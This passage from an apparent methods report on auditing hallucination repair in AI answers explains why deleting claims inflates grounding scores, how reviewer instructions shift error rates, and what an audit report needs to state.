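All three methods lowered the share of flagged answers, and every judge ranked them in the same order, with deletion first. The judges disagreed widely about the size of the effect, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

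Deletion often removed sound content along with the error. One claim said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting kept the prison term. Replacement also failed at times, as when it swapped a claim about a restaurant's ambiance for a complaint about the menu. The study's measure of retained content still counted this as text kept.

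The system also edited 83.5% of clean answers, and deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each one it edited. The checker's low precision explains much of this. Among the claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, the checker flagged 85.8% of those with a marked error, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged had one. RAGTruth's missing labels may have lowered this precision figure.

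### Why deleting text improves the score

The judges counted an answer as hallucinated if they found at least one unsupported passage, so a shorter answer gave them fewer chances to find one. Suppose a judge flags each claim with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. It will flag at least one claim in 61% of answers with nine claims (1 − 0.9⁹) and 47% of answers with six (1 − 0.9⁶). Deleting a third of the claims at random would lower the measured hallucination rate by 14 percentage points. The study did not include random deletion as a comparison, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right claims.

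A score based on the share of supported claims has the same weakness. A Harwick answer with three supported claims and one unsupported claim scores 75%. Deleting the unsupported claim raises the score to 100%, and so does deleting everything except the opening date.

An auditor should therefore count the supported claims that remain after repair. Gupta did this for the credit card explanations and found that repair significantly reduced the number of verified claims per explanation for two of the three models. A random-deletion control would also help, and people should compare a sample of answers before and after repair to see whether the repaired versions still answer the question.

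### What an audit report must state

The reviewers' instructions can affect an error rate as much as the system does. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited notes on medical consultations written by three AI products. They gave a model 1,295 suspected errors and told it to reject any it could defensibly reject, and it confirmed 9.3%. With a more lenient instruction and the same evidence and settings, it confirmed 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. An error rate therefore can't be interpreted unless the report also gives the reviewers' instructions.

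A grounding audit report should state:

- which version of the corpus the auditor used, and whether each check covered the cited passages, the retrieved context or the whole corpus
- what counted as one item or claim, and whether true but unsupported details counted as errors
- which checker and judge the auditor used, with their versions, thresholds and full instructions
- how many items the checker flagged and passed, how many of each people read, and how many of those were wrong
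- how the auditor chose the samples, and whether reviewers could see the checker's verdict
- the estimated error rate, precision and recall, with intervals and separate figures for dates and numbers, names, and denials
- how many planted errors the checker caught, separately from its recall on real errors
- after any repair, how many supported claims remained, how many sound answers changed, and how many answers the system withheld
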